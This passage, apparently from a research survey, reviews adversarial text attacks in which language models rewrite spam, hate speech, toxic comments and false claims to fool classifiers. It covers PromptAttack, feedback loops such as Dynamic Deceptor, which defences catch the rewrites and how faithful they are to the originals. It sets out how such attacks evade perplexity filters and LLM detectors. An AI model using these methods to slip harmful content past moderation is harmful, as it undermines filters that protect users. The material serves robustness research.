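| PromptAttack, no examples | 50.82% | 63.20% | 42.54% |
| PromptAttack, five examples | 40.08% | 61.80% | 48.34% |

PromptAttack has the highest average on every model, but it had nine attempts at each text. No single edit, with or without examples, averaged more than 17% against GPT-3.5, compared with 25.51% for AdvGLUE. PromptAttack's lead over AdvGLUE on that model therefore depends on checking nine rewordings against the target and keeping one that works.

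The texts in AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ were written against other models, so they weren't adapted to GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues considered it too expensive to run the older attacks directly on GPT-3.5. Their results therefore show that PromptAttack beats older texts transferred from other models, but not that an instruction beats a search against the same model.

The three sets were also filtered differently. All of AdvGLUE's texts counted, on the grounds that its makers had already checked them. AdvGLUE++ texts had to meet only the 15% limit, while PromptAttack texts had to meet both that limit and a similarity threshold. The threshold was the average score of AdvGLUE's texts, so any AdvGLUE text below that average would have failed it.

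The filter explains most of AdvGLUE++'s low success rate on GPT-3.5, which was 6.64% with the filter and 39.23% without it. Unfiltered, AdvGLUE++ also did better on RTE than PromptAttack without examples (51.78% against 43.88%). Xu and colleagues argue that unfiltered rates are meaningless, and some of the texts support this. In one, a headline about the band Phish playing a final concert in Vermont became near-gibberish ending "in green". They also compared the three sets at equal similarity thresholds, which is a fairer test. On QNLI, with a threshold of 0.95, PromptAttack with five examples succeeded almost 48% of the time, while both older sets had success rates below 10%.

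The averages for Llama 2 need more caution. On QNLI, PromptAttack without examples fooled the 7-billion-parameter model 5 to 7% of the time when the classification prompt contained no labelled samples, and 83 to 88% of the time when it did. The reported 45.62% averages these very different results. Xu and colleagues suspect that the labelled samples confused the model. The low figures may not mean the model was robust, since a model that gave every text the same label would never change its answer under attack.

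GPT-3.5's answers varied less with the prompt. Xu and colleagues also tested some defences on this model. Asking it to reason step by step before classifying film reviews raised the attack's success rate from 76.98% to 85.74%. Another defence rejects texts with high perplexity, which are hard for a language model to predict. It lowered the average success rate only from 48.34% to 47.72%, so most of the successful rewordings had too low a perplexity for the filter to reject.

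### What the five examples changed

In the version with examples, the third part of the prompt also contains the five pairs for the requested edit, with an arrow between the two sentences of each pair. The pairs had to illustrate the edit, but they didn't need to have ever fooled a model. Xu and colleagues compared five examples with none but didn't compare different sets of five, so their results don't show how much a better choice of examples could help.

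On GPT-3.5, the five examples raised the average success rate by 5.8 points, but 55% of the total gain came from film reviews, where the rate rose by 19.2 points. The gain was 8.6 points on QNLI and between 0.6 and 2.6 on the other four sets of results. The small gains may still be real, because on QQP and RTE the examples helped with all four types of classification prompt, though only by one to four points.

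The results for single edits show where the gains came from.

| Edit (GPT-3.5) | Film reviews: none → five | RTE: none → five | Average: none → five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 4.31 → 3.13% | 8.58 → 8.44% | 10.09 → 10.05% |
| Change letters | 17.76 → 18.87% | 11.07 → 12.61% | 14.60 → 16.58% |
| Add characters at the end | 3.87 → 5.51% | 7.28 → 8.95% | 8.85 → 10.37% |
| Replace with synonyms | 1.38 → 6.44% | 3.81 → 5.90% | 3.23 → 6.76% |
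| Delete words | 4.88 → 6.20% | 4.23 → 8.50% | 5.31 → 8.41% |
| Add neutral words | 21.69 → 33.66% | 7.55 → 9.44% | 9.67 → 13.36% |
| Add a user name | 22.36 → 25.75% | 8.85 → 10.45% | 13.70 → 15.23% |
| Paraphrase | 10.41 → 39.18% | 7.90 → 5.81% | 9.57 → 14.96% |
| Change sentence structure | 17.55 → 48.87% | 9.78 → 9.36% | 11.75 → 16.99% |

The largest jumps are in the last two rows, and they come almost entirely from film reviews. Excluding film reviews, the average for changing the sentence structure is 10.6% both with and without examples, and the average for paraphrasing rises only from 9.4% to 10.1%. On RTE, the examples made paraphrasing two points less successful. Xu and colleagues don't explain that fall, which could be chance, but a 31-point rise is much harder to explain that way.

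The gains for the word edits were mostly smaller, but all three edits improved in all six sets of results. The success rate of synonym replacement roughly doubled.

### Learning the form

Examples could help by teaching the attacker model what misleads a classifier, or by teaching it what an acceptable answer looks like, such as how much to change and how to lay out the result. Xu and colleagues also report the ensemble's success rates without the filter, which help to separate these two effects.

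| Average success rate | Unfiltered, no examples | Unfiltered, five examples | Filtered, no examples | Filtered, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 71.73% | 72.63% | 50.82% | 40.08% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 82.31% | 83.17% | 63.20% | 61.80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.90% | 59.15% | 42.54% | 48.34% |

The examples had a noticeable effect only with the filter in place. Without it, they made almost no difference to any of the three models, and on GPT-3.5 they slightly lowered the success rate in five of the six sets of results. So the examples helped GPT-3.5 flip labels with rewordings that stayed close enough to the original to count, but on average they didn't help it flip more labels.

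Film reviews are a partial exception because the unfiltered rate also rose, from 89.20% to 94.05%. But most of the gain in the filtered rate still came from more successes passing the filter. Of the reviews that GPT-3.5 could flip, the share that remained successes after filtering rose from 63% without examples to 80% with five. Had that share stayed at 63%, the examples would have raised the filtered rate by about 3 points instead of 19.

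This skill is still useful to an attacker, because it is harder to fool a classifier with a small change than with a large one. A text that passes the filter may still have changed in meaning. In one published example of a change to sentence structure, the original review called a film an endurance challenge with virtually nothing of interest in it, and the new version called the challenge "exhilarating". GPT-3.5 labelled the new version positive, and a human reader might also be unsure that it was negative.

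The smaller Llama 2 model also learned from the examples, but it copied the layout of the five pairs, returning the original sentence, an arrow and then the new sentence. The prompt had explicitly asked for the new sentence alone, which is what GPT-3.5 returned. For the review "too much of the humor falls flat", Llama 2 repeated the sentence, added the arrow and wrote that the humor "resonates deeply", followed by a random user name.

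An output like this can easily flip a label, since half of it praises the film. That would explain why the unfiltered success rate didn't fall. But the output is also twice as long as the original text, which breaks the 15% limit on changed words, so the filter rejects many such outputs. According to Xu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model always wrote in this format when it had examples. But its filtered success rate was 40.08%, so either some outputs didn't use the format or some of the doubled texts passed as sentence edits, which have no limit on changed words.

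Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's size, arguing that Llama 2 understood the examples less well than GPT-3.5 did. The 13-billion-parameter version fits this explanation, because its average fell by only 1.4 points and its success on film reviews rose. But the smaller model did pick up a pattern from the examples, copying the layout of the pairs instead of following the written instruction. Putting the two sentences of each pair on separate labelled lines might have avoided the problem, or a short program could have deleted everything up to the arrow. Xu and colleagues tried neither, so the drop from 50.82% to 40.08% may reflect the punctuation of the examples more than their content.

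### The 2025 re-test

These success rates are for models from 2023. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran PromptAttack against two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They used the version with five examples and all nine edits, and removed both parts of the filter to run the attack at full strength. That unfiltered version had averaged a 59.15% success rate on GPT-3.5.

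PromptAttack almost never worked against the newer models. The tests covered both models on five collections of text, two of spam and one each of hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims. Seven of the ten success rates were exactly zero, and the highest was 1.15%. Each of the other three is consistent with a single success among 87 to 100 texts.

Sultana and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better and that small, fixed kinds of edit no longer mislead them. The size of the drop supports this, but the tasks changed along with the models. A sentence from a film review can be ironic or mixed, so one added word may change how a model classifies it. A typical spam message contains several signs that it is spam, and a typo or an extra user name removes none of them. In 2023, the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 without the filter already ranged from 43% on RTE to 94%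 on film reviews. Running the same attack on GLUE with the newer models would show how much of the drop was due to the models.

In the same paper, Sultana and colleagues introduce two attacks that revise a text after each failed attempt. On the texts in the re-test, these attacks flipped between 25% and 100% of the labels, depending on the task and model. Word-by-word search still worked on newer models too. Belde and colleagues, also in 2025, used it to fool a version of Llama 3 on nearly all IMDb reviews.

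## Attacks that revise a text from the target's feedback

PromptAttack requests nine rewordings without giving the attacker model feedback on whether any of them worked. Since 2024, several attacks have had a language model change a text, check the result and change it again, as a person would to get a message past a spam filter.

### A growing list of scored attempts

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used three open models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5, to attack a BERT classifier for hate speech. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task. They used 643 Twitter posts, which the classifier scored at 0.79 on average. Posts scoring below 0.5 counted as harmless.

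Their prompt began with a definition of adversarial examples made by changing characters, then told the attacker model to change only a few characters at a time, lower the classifier's score and keep the changes inconspicuous. It ended with a list of the versions tried so far and their scores. At first the list held only the original post. The classifier scored each new version, which was then added to the list, and the loop ended when a score fell below 0.5 or after 50 updates.

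For a short film review, the list might look like this after two attempts (the scores are invented):

| Version | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| A dull, slow film | 0.93 |
| A dull, s1ow film | 0.91 |
| A du1l, slow film | 0.72 |

Changing "dull" lowered the score much more than changing "slow", so the obvious next step is to change "dull" again. TextFooler finds which words most affect the score by deleting each word in turn. The attacker model can instead infer this from the list, as it infers other patterns from examples in its prompt.

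The list therefore acts as a set of in-context examples. The loop starts a new list for each post, so all the entries are versions of one text. They include the failures, and their scores come from the target. PromptAttack's five pairs, by contrast, came from other sentences and showed only how to make a certain kind of edit.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) had proposed the same use of a scored list for problems unrelated to attacks. A sample prompt in *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) lists opening sentences for answers to school mathematics problems. "The solution to this involves" has a score of 37 and "Let's solve the problem" has 72. The model has to write an opening that scores higher, whereas the attack aims for a lower score.

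Struppek and colleagues ran each attacker model twice, once with no limit on edit size and once with a limit of ten character changes per step. The table gives the success rates, along with the average number of character edits and the average spelling similarity for the successful texts.

| Attacker model | Limit per step | Success rate | Character edits | Similarity in spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
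| Mistral-7B | none | 75.0% | 26.8 | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 69.8% | 14.1 | 89.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 90.5% | 27.7 | 77.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 | 76.8% | 16.2 | 86.4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | none | 96.7% | 55.3 | 49.6% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 10 | 45.4% | 14.3 | 86.3% |

OpenChat had the highest success rate without the limit and the lowest with it. The similarity measure is one minus the number of edits divided by the combined length of the two texts, so a text with every character changed but the same length would score 50%. OpenChat's average of 49.6% suggests that many of its successful versions were new sentences. Struppek and colleagues found that some of these versions reversed the meaning of the post, in which case the classifier's new answer may be correct. Mistral's success rate fell by only five points with the limit, and the researchers considered it the most dependable of the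 three models.

The attacks needed an average of four to seven updates, far fewer than the number of queries TextFooler needs. However, the task was different, and the hate speech classifier's scores started fairly close to the threshold. Struppek and colleagues didn't run the loop without the scores, so some of the successes may have come simply from having up to 50 tries.

### Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor

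Dynamic Deceptor, one of the two attacks that Sultana and colleagues published in November 2025, adds a written explanation of why one version of a text did better than another, which a list of scores doesn't provide. The target is a large language model that classifies texts from a prompt, and the attack needs only the label it returns.

The attack divides the work into four roles, and one model fills all of them with a different prompt for each:

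1. An explainer receives the text and the target's label and writes down why the text might have that label. For a negative film review, it might point to the word "dull" and to a complaint about the length.
2. A planner turns the explanation into instructions for this particular text, such as describing the pace in milder words.
3. A writer follows the instructions.
4. A checker scores the new text from 1 to 10 for similarity in meaning to the original.

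The attack succeeds if the target mislabels the new text and the similarity score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the explainer suggests why the attempt failed, the planner uses that explanation and the similarity score to revise its instructions, and the writer tries again, for up to eight rounds. The planner and the writer each keep a running chat history, so their prompts accumulate earlier attempts, as in the 2024 study.

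The explanation is a guess about the target, because the explainer has no access to the computation that produced the label. This is true even when the same model explains and classifies, since it does each in a separate conversation.

Static Deceptor leaves out the explainer and the planner but keeps the checker. After each attempt, the writer receives a fixed message stating whether the text fooled the target and whether it was similar enough to the original, with no further guidance on how to revise it.

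Sultana and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 spam text messages, 300 texts from a second spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 flagrantly false news claims. They attacked only the texts that the target had classified correctly. In the table of success rates, the same model is both attacker and target.

| Task | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama 3 70B, Dynamic | Llama 3 70B, Static |
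|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False news claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-4o, the explainer and planner made a large difference only for spam text messages, where they doubled the success rate. The other gaps are no bigger than the variation between runs. In a separate comparison of similarity thresholds, Dynamic Deceptor with the same threshold fooled GPT-4o on 69% of toxic comments and 59.5% of false news claims, about six points below the figures in the table.

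On Llama 3, Static Deceptor did better on both spam collections, probably because the checker was lenient. Sultana and colleagues read its outputs and found that many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet Llama 3 had given them high similarity scores. They recommend GPT-4o as the checker. The very high rates for hate speech also call for caution, because the planner sometimes told the writer to remove the hostile language, which can change the correct label.

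On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost an average of $0.070 per text and Static Deceptor $0.015. On Llama 3, they took 0.117 and 0.025 GPU hours, almost the same ratio. Their average success rates on GPT-4o over the five tasks were 67% and 60%, so each success cost about 10 cents with Dynamic Deceptor and 2.5 cents with Static Deceptor. Someone who needs many adversarial texts, and doesn't mind which originals they come from, would get about four times as many for the same money with Static Deceptor, which leaves out the explanations.

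### When another model does the writing

An attacker often won't know which model runs a filter. To simulate this, Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o fill all four roles of Dynamic Deceptor while Llama 3 70B was the target. The attack still queried Llama 3 in every round, so this is not a test of transfer. (In a separate test, most of the finished texts also fooled models that the attack had never queried.)

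GPT-4o's success rates against Llama 3 were 53.1% for spam text messages, 47.8% for the second spam collection, 93.1% for hate speech, 53.0% for toxic comments and 60.9% for false news claims. All five are lower than Llama 3's rates against itself. Four are within five points of GPT-4o's rates against itself, but the rate for toxic comments is 22 points lower. Sultana and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on the attacker model's writing ability.

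But the checker changed along with the writer. GPT-4o's similarity scores were more reliable than Llama 3's, and the threshold for the mixed runs was 7 instead of 6. When Llama 3 attacked itself with a threshold of 7, its success rate on spam text messages fell to 40.6%, below GPT-4o's 53.1%. On false news claims it stayed at 100%, which could mean that Llama 3 finds its own weaknesses easily or that its checker accepts almost any text. Using GPT-4o as the checker for both writers would help to distinguish these explanations.

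### How much the feedback adds

A notable share of Dynamic Deceptor's successes came early, some before any revision. The language model writes the first version of a text with the help of an explanation and a plan, but without feedback on earlier attempts. The successes before revision therefore show that a language model can often guess what to change without that feedback.

Success in a later round doesn't prove that feedback helped, because every round is also another try. If a single try had a 30% chance of fooling the target, and the tries were independent, then at least one of eight tries without feedback would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). A fair test has to give the attacker model the same number of tries with and without feedback.

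In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four systems that look up evidence for a political claim and then judge it true or false. Three search the web and use language models, and the fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that matches keywords. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another revised the rewriter's instructions after each failure. The attack could query the target ten times and received only its verdicts.

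| Target | No feedback | Last attempt only | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL (runs on Qwen2-VL-72B) | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| Verifact (runs on GPT-4o-mini) | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

Including the full record of attempts raised the attack's success rate by 4 to 10 percentage points against the three modern systems. Each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the gain against Verifact could be chance, but the ten-point gain against ICL is unlikely to be. Without feedback, the attack reached between two thirds and nine tenths of its success rate with the full record. With the full record, 60 to 75% of the successes came in the first four tries.

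Some of the gain may come from learning to pass the similarity checks, because the feedback included their results as well as the target's output. PromptAttack's five examples helped GPT-3.5 in a similar way.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, October 2026) shows that feedback can help an attacker model very little when the model cannot write the kind of text it needs. The study used a classifier that separates true stories about people's lives from invented ones. Llama 3.3 70B had up to ten tries to rewrite a story so that the classifier changed its label, and each prompt listed the earlier tries with the classifier's labels and confidence. Rewriting an invented story doesn't make its events real, so the correct label stays the same as long as the rewrite tells the same story.

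When Llama 3.3 had to make invented stories look true to a classifier, plain paraphrasing with no mention of the classifier succeeded 35.4% of the time. With the adversarial instruction, the first try succeeded 53.8% of the time, and allowing up to ten tries raised the rate to 90.6%. This increase again combines the effects of feedback and extra tries. At the first-try rate, three independent tries would already produce at least one success 90% of the time.

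The attack rarely worked in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 made true stories look invented in only 4.2% of cases, even with ten tries and the full list of scores. Human participants with the same instructions and feedback succeeded 52.2% of the time, after the researchers had removed the human rewrites that kept the meaning least well. People changed a story in different ways depending on the goal. For example, they added more words about thinking and reduced sensory detail to make it look invented. Llama 3.3 used fewer words about thinking and more sensory detail whichever verdict it was aiming for, and it kept making the same kind of changes even though the scores showed that its attempts were failing.

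Pfründer and colleagues also tried two newer attacker models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, but neither did better overall than Llama 3.3. Averaged over both directions, Gemma 4 lowered the classifier's confidence by 31 points and Qwen3-Next by 27, compared with 39 for Llama 3.3. Qwen3-Next did, however, do better than Llama 3.3 at making true stories look invented. The target was ModernBERT, a recent but small classifier. Neither of the 2026 studies attacked that year's leading language models, so we don't yet know how well such a loop would work against them.

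### A label and a reason instead of a derivative

Feedback may contribute little because it gives the attacker much less information than a gradient does. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible word swap at once. The 2024 loop gets one number for each attempt, which lets the attacker model rank its earlier versions. An attack that sees only labels can't rank its failed attempts, because they all get the same label.

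The verbal reason has to fill this gap. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) draws the same comparison for programs that improve prompts, in which a written criticism of a prompt's errors takes the place of a gradient. But a gradient is measured on the target, while a reason reflects what the attacker model has learned about spam or film reviews in general. The reason can be wrong about the particular target, but it will often be right before the first query, which would explain the early successes. It can also lead the attacker to restructure a whole message, which HotFlip's estimates for single-word swaps don't cover.

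A change in the classifier's label can also be weak evidence that the attacker's reasoning was sound. *iFlip* (2026) describes a similar loop for a task where the writer is supposed to change a text's correct label with as small an edit as possible. In one case, the classifier switched between "contradiction" and "neutral" on nearly identical texts. When a text is this close to the boundary between two labels, almost any edit may flip the classifier's answer.

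### Filters, detectors and paraphrasing

The gradient of the target's loss also doesn't measure whether a sentence reads well. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* notes that gradient-guided swaps tend to produce nonsensical text. Word-by-word search has a similar problem. GPT-4o rated only 38% of the film reviews altered by *LBA* as fluent, and between 28% and 34% of those altered by four competing attacks. A perplexity filter can flag some of this text.

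A perplexity filter, which rejects text that is hard for a language model to predict, catches very little when a language model writes the whole text. Sultana and colleagues set a filter to reject at most 1% of unaltered texts. Depending on the task and model, it missed 91 to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts and 77 to 100% of Static Deceptor's. A version that examined short stretches of text separately missed at least 97% of both. The rewrites by Bethany and colleagues had average perplexities between 73 and 111, compared with 207 for the human-written claims, so a perplexity filter would tend to reject the human-written claims first.

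Sultana and colleagues also asked a language model whether a text contained adversarial changes. The model missed at least 92% of the altered texts in every test and flagged up to 32% of the unaltered ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, it flagged a larger share of unaltered texts than of altered ones. In the GPT-4o test on toxic comments, for example, it flagged 26% of the originals and 4% of Dynamic Deceptor's versions. The model had no original to compare each text with, so it was probably reacting to hostile or suspicious content, which the attack had toned down.

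In a third defence, GPT-4o paraphrased each adversarial text before the target classified it. This restored the correct label for 14 to 40% of the spam but for no more than 10% of the other texts. Paraphrasing may fail on hate speech because GPT-4o also softens hostile language, making the hate speech even harder to recognise.

Bethany and colleagues had more success with a defence that simplifies claims. Their attack's rewrites were 28 to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read, with many hedging words such as "reportedly", so they had GPT-4o simplify each claim before the system checked it. The attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL, from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity's Sonar. They appear to have simplified finished rewrites without running the attack again with the defence in place. An attacker who could query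 the defended system might find rewrites that still work after simplification, so these reductions may be close to the most this defence can achieve.

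## Whether the rewritten text keeps its label

A rewrite can change the target model's answer by changing what the text means. For example, an attacker model might turn "The film is a dull, lazy mess" into "The film takes its time and won't suit everyone". If the classifier no longer labels the review negative, the new label may well be correct, in which case the attack only appears to have succeeded.

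Rewrites that fool the classifier are more likely to have changed the text's true label than rewrites that fail. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared word edits made by people with those of a genetic search attack, and had readers judge whether the sentiment had survived. The search attack's edits kept the sentiment in 98% of cases when they failed to fool the classifier, and in 86% when they succeeded. For the edits made by people, the figures were 90% and 58%. We should expect this difference, because a good classifier changes its prediction when the sentiment really changes. Researchers therefore need to check the successful rewrites specifically, since a random sample of all rewrites will underestimate how often the successful ones change the label.

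Single-word swaps are fairly easy to check because the rest of the sentence stays the same, so a reader or a program can compare the old word with the new one. A free rewrite may share almost no words with the original. For example, "I looked at my watch twice in the first hour" is a fair rewording of "This film is too long". A checker then has to compare the two texts as wholes and notice anything the rewrite has left out, added or toned down.

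### Four ways to measure fidelity

The simplest measure is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the original. Adding "not" after "would" in the invented review "I would recommend this film to anyone who likes slow family dramas" reverses its label, but changes only one word in twelve, or 8%. That is well within the 15% limit that AdvGLUE and PromptAttack set for word edits. A faithful paraphrase keeps the label but may replace nearly every word, so neither project applies the limit to paraphrases.

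BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model gives every word in both texts a vector that depends on its context. For each word in the new text, the program finds the most similar word in the original, and the average of these similarities is called precision. Doing the same for each word in the original gives recall. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the two:

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

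Suppose that the twelve original words in the film review each match their counterparts with a similarity of 0.98, and that the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.60. Then precision is (12 × 0.98 + 0.60) ÷ 13 = 0.95, recall is 0.98 and the score is about 0.97. These similarities are invented, but they show how little one added negation can lower a score that averages over every word.

Sentence-embedding similarity compares two texts using a single vector for each, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are mostly unrelated. Two reviews of the same film in nearly the same words tend to get similar vectors, even if one recommends the film and the other doesn't.

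Sultana and colleagues give two pairs of texts that show how wrong both measures can be. In the first pair, one sentence calls a project a complete success that exceeded all expectations, and the other calls it a complete failure that fell short of them. In the second, a spam message asks the reader to phone a customer service number, and its rewrite presents the call as a routine billing matter.

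| Pair | BERTScore | Sentence-embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Spam and billing notice | 0.83 | 0.29 |

The opposite statements score higher on both measures than two messages written to get the same thing from the reader. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough for the billing notice to pass would also let the opposite statements pass. They would even pass PromptAttack's BERTScore threshold of about 0.93, if both studies computed the score the same way.

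The two measures still differ in practice. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) looked for texts that fool the validity check itself and found that a sentence encoder worked well as a constraint on attacks, while BERTScore was "nearly ineffectual".

The fourth measure is a similarity score from a language model. GPT-4o, as Dynamic Deceptor's checker, gave the success and failure sentences 1 out of 10, so a language model can catch a reversal that the other measures miss. The scores are cruder than the scale suggests, though. Llama 3 gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs a 6 or more, so its scores effectively only separated similar from dissimilar.

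The measures can also give very different results for the same texts. When Llama 3 rewrote hateful tweets and also served as the checker, the rewrites averaged 7.7 out of 10, but their average sentence-embedding similarity to the originals was only 0.10. Sultana and colleagues prefer the checker, and the billing notice shows why a low similarity doesn't necessarily mean a rewrite has failed. But it could also mean that the rewrites lost much of the content, and someone would have to read them to find out.

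Asking a second language model for the correct label would be more direct than asking about similarity, but the rewritten text might fool that model too. The model would be acting as a classifier, and most of Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts also fooled classifiers that the attack had never queried.

### What readers found in word-by-word attacks

The best-known human check is the screening Wang and colleagues did in 2021 to build AdvGLUE. They write in the abstract that around 90% of automatically generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support so strong a claim.

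A screening program first discarded texts that fooled the model they were written against but not two related models, along with word edits over the 15% limit. This removed 60 to 80% of the texts before anyone read them. A text that fails to fool a second model may still be a faithful rewording.

Crowd workers who had correctly labelled at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples then read the rest. Five workers labelled each adversarial text, which was kept only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Of the texts that reached this stage, 30 to 40% failed because the workers disagreed too much and 20 to 30% because the label had changed. The workers therefore rejected 50 to 70% of what they read, or about 10 to 28% of all the texts, which is far below 90%.

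For film reviews, the whole process cut TextFooler's average success rate from 95.4% to 9.0%. TextBugger, an attack based on typos, left the clearest labels. Before the screening, agreement among the workers on film reviews was 0.50 for TextBugger and 0.20 for TextFooler, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was, but the near-synonyms TextFooler substitutes may look fine and still leave them unsure what the reviewer thought.

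Morris and colleagues had people judge whether the rewritten text kept its meaning, rather than its label. They took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and showed each example to ten people beside its original, with the differences highlighted. The judges rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the older genetic attack 2.70.

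The wording of the question affects how people judge a rewrite. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. In one review, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive. Only one word in eight had changed, and the rewrite passed TextFooler's checks on word vectors and sentence similarity. Many people would call the two versions similar, but far fewer would agree that they mean the same thing.

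Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 between the vectors of swapped words and to 0.98 between sentence vectors, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets.

Not all of the lost successes had changed the label, because a test of meaning rejects rewrites that alter the meaning whether or not they also change the label. Both kinds occur among TextFooler's rewrites. It turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which alters the reviewer's meaning slightly but doesn't make the comment negative. It also turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one, which does change the label.

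Of the three limits, the one on word pairs reduced the success rate the most. Removing it raised the success rate on short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence check raised it only to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker to 11.6%. Free rewrites are harder to check because they have no swapped words for a program to compare, so this limit can't be applied to them.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 adults to judge whether film reviews or similar texts, some of them altered by nine word-based attacks, were positive or negative. They gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. For four of the attacks, more than 80% of the altered texts kept their labels, and the results did not differ significantly from those for the originals. The other five did differ significantly, so a correction that fits one attack can't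 be assumed to fit another.

### TREPAT's two linguists

There is less evidence of this kind for rewrites by language models. In the most careful assessment, a blind comparison by Przybyła and colleagues, two linguists examined 350 cases in which both TREPAT and the best older attack had succeeded. For each case, they saw the original and both rewrites and chose the rewrite that better preserved the meaning. They could answer "both" or "neither" but were told to choose one even when the difference was small.

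When the two linguists had a preference, they chose TREPAT 64% of the time for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for news articles. Both linguists judged the same quarter of the data, and they agreed in 75% of the cases where both made a clear choice.

These figures compare the attacks with each other but don't measure how often either one kept the label. The linguists also had instructions not to judge whether the texts were credible, which is what the labels were about. The older attacks were weak competition. In one fact-checking example, BERT-Attack changed the claimed release year of *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false, so the classifier was right to change its answer. TREPAT's version clumsily repeated the word "american" but left the year alone, so it was easy to prefer.

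Przybyła and colleagues also noticed that language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. TREPAT's limits on the size of a change removed most of these. An attack that lets the language model rewrite a whole message has no such limits to filter them out.

### What Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor changed

Sultana and colleagues read some of their attacks' outputs and reported several ways the content had changed. They give no counts, so we don't know how common these failures were.

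Hateful and toxic texts became milder, partly because the planner's instructions sometimes included softening them. Some may no longer fit their original label, but not every softened text is a false success. Sultana and colleagues found that one toxicity detector gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence advising people not to use a particular insult. A classifier that reacts so strongly to single words may also miss hostility once those words are gone. Someone therefore has to read each rewrite to decide whether it is still hostile.

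The spam rewrites also lost content. Some were the fragments that Llama 3 accepted as similar, and others replaced a link, phone number or email address with a placeholder.

With false news, the attacker model sometimes inserted fictional scenarios, and the checker again scored the results as similar. Smaller changes can also affect whether the original label still applies. One original claimed that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The explainer wrote that this was probably false because the Department of Energy had made the decision. The attacker model changed the claim to say that he had supported the guarantee. Most of the wording is the same, but the explainer's reason doesn't refute the new claim. Someone would have to check whether the congressman supported the guarantee before counting the classifier's new verdict as an error.

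The same model usually wrote and checked the text, which may be part of the problem. A model that treats a milder version as a fair rewording when it writes will probably do the same when it grades.

### Correcting the success rate

Suppose an attack starts from 100 texts that the target classified correctly and changes its answer on 80 of them. Annotators read the 80 and find that 30 no longer have their original label. Those 30 are failed attempts:

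corrected success rate = (80 − 30) ÷ 100 = 50%

The denominator stays at 100. Dropping the 30 texts would give 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, so the attack would score higher for producing invalid rewrites.

At most 50 of the rewrites can count as successes. Some of these may be too ambiguous to have a clear label, and a stricter study would exclude them too. This limit applies only to this batch. An attack usually stops at its first apparent success, so with a better checker it might have continued and found valid rewrites for some of the 30 excluded texts.

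Readers also make mistakes on unaltered texts, and a careful correction allows for that. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, readers disagreed with the recorded label for 28.1% of the altered texts, but also for 11.2% of the originals. Let c be the share of altered texts whose label really changed, and assume that readers misjudge altered texts as often as originals. They then match the recorded label on 88.8% of the texts whose label survived and, by mistake, on 11.2% of the others:

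0.888 × (1 − c) + 0.112 × c = 0.719

This gives c ≈ 0.22, so on that assumption about 22% of the altered texts had changed their label, rather than 28%. If the altered texts were harder to read, the true share would be even lower.

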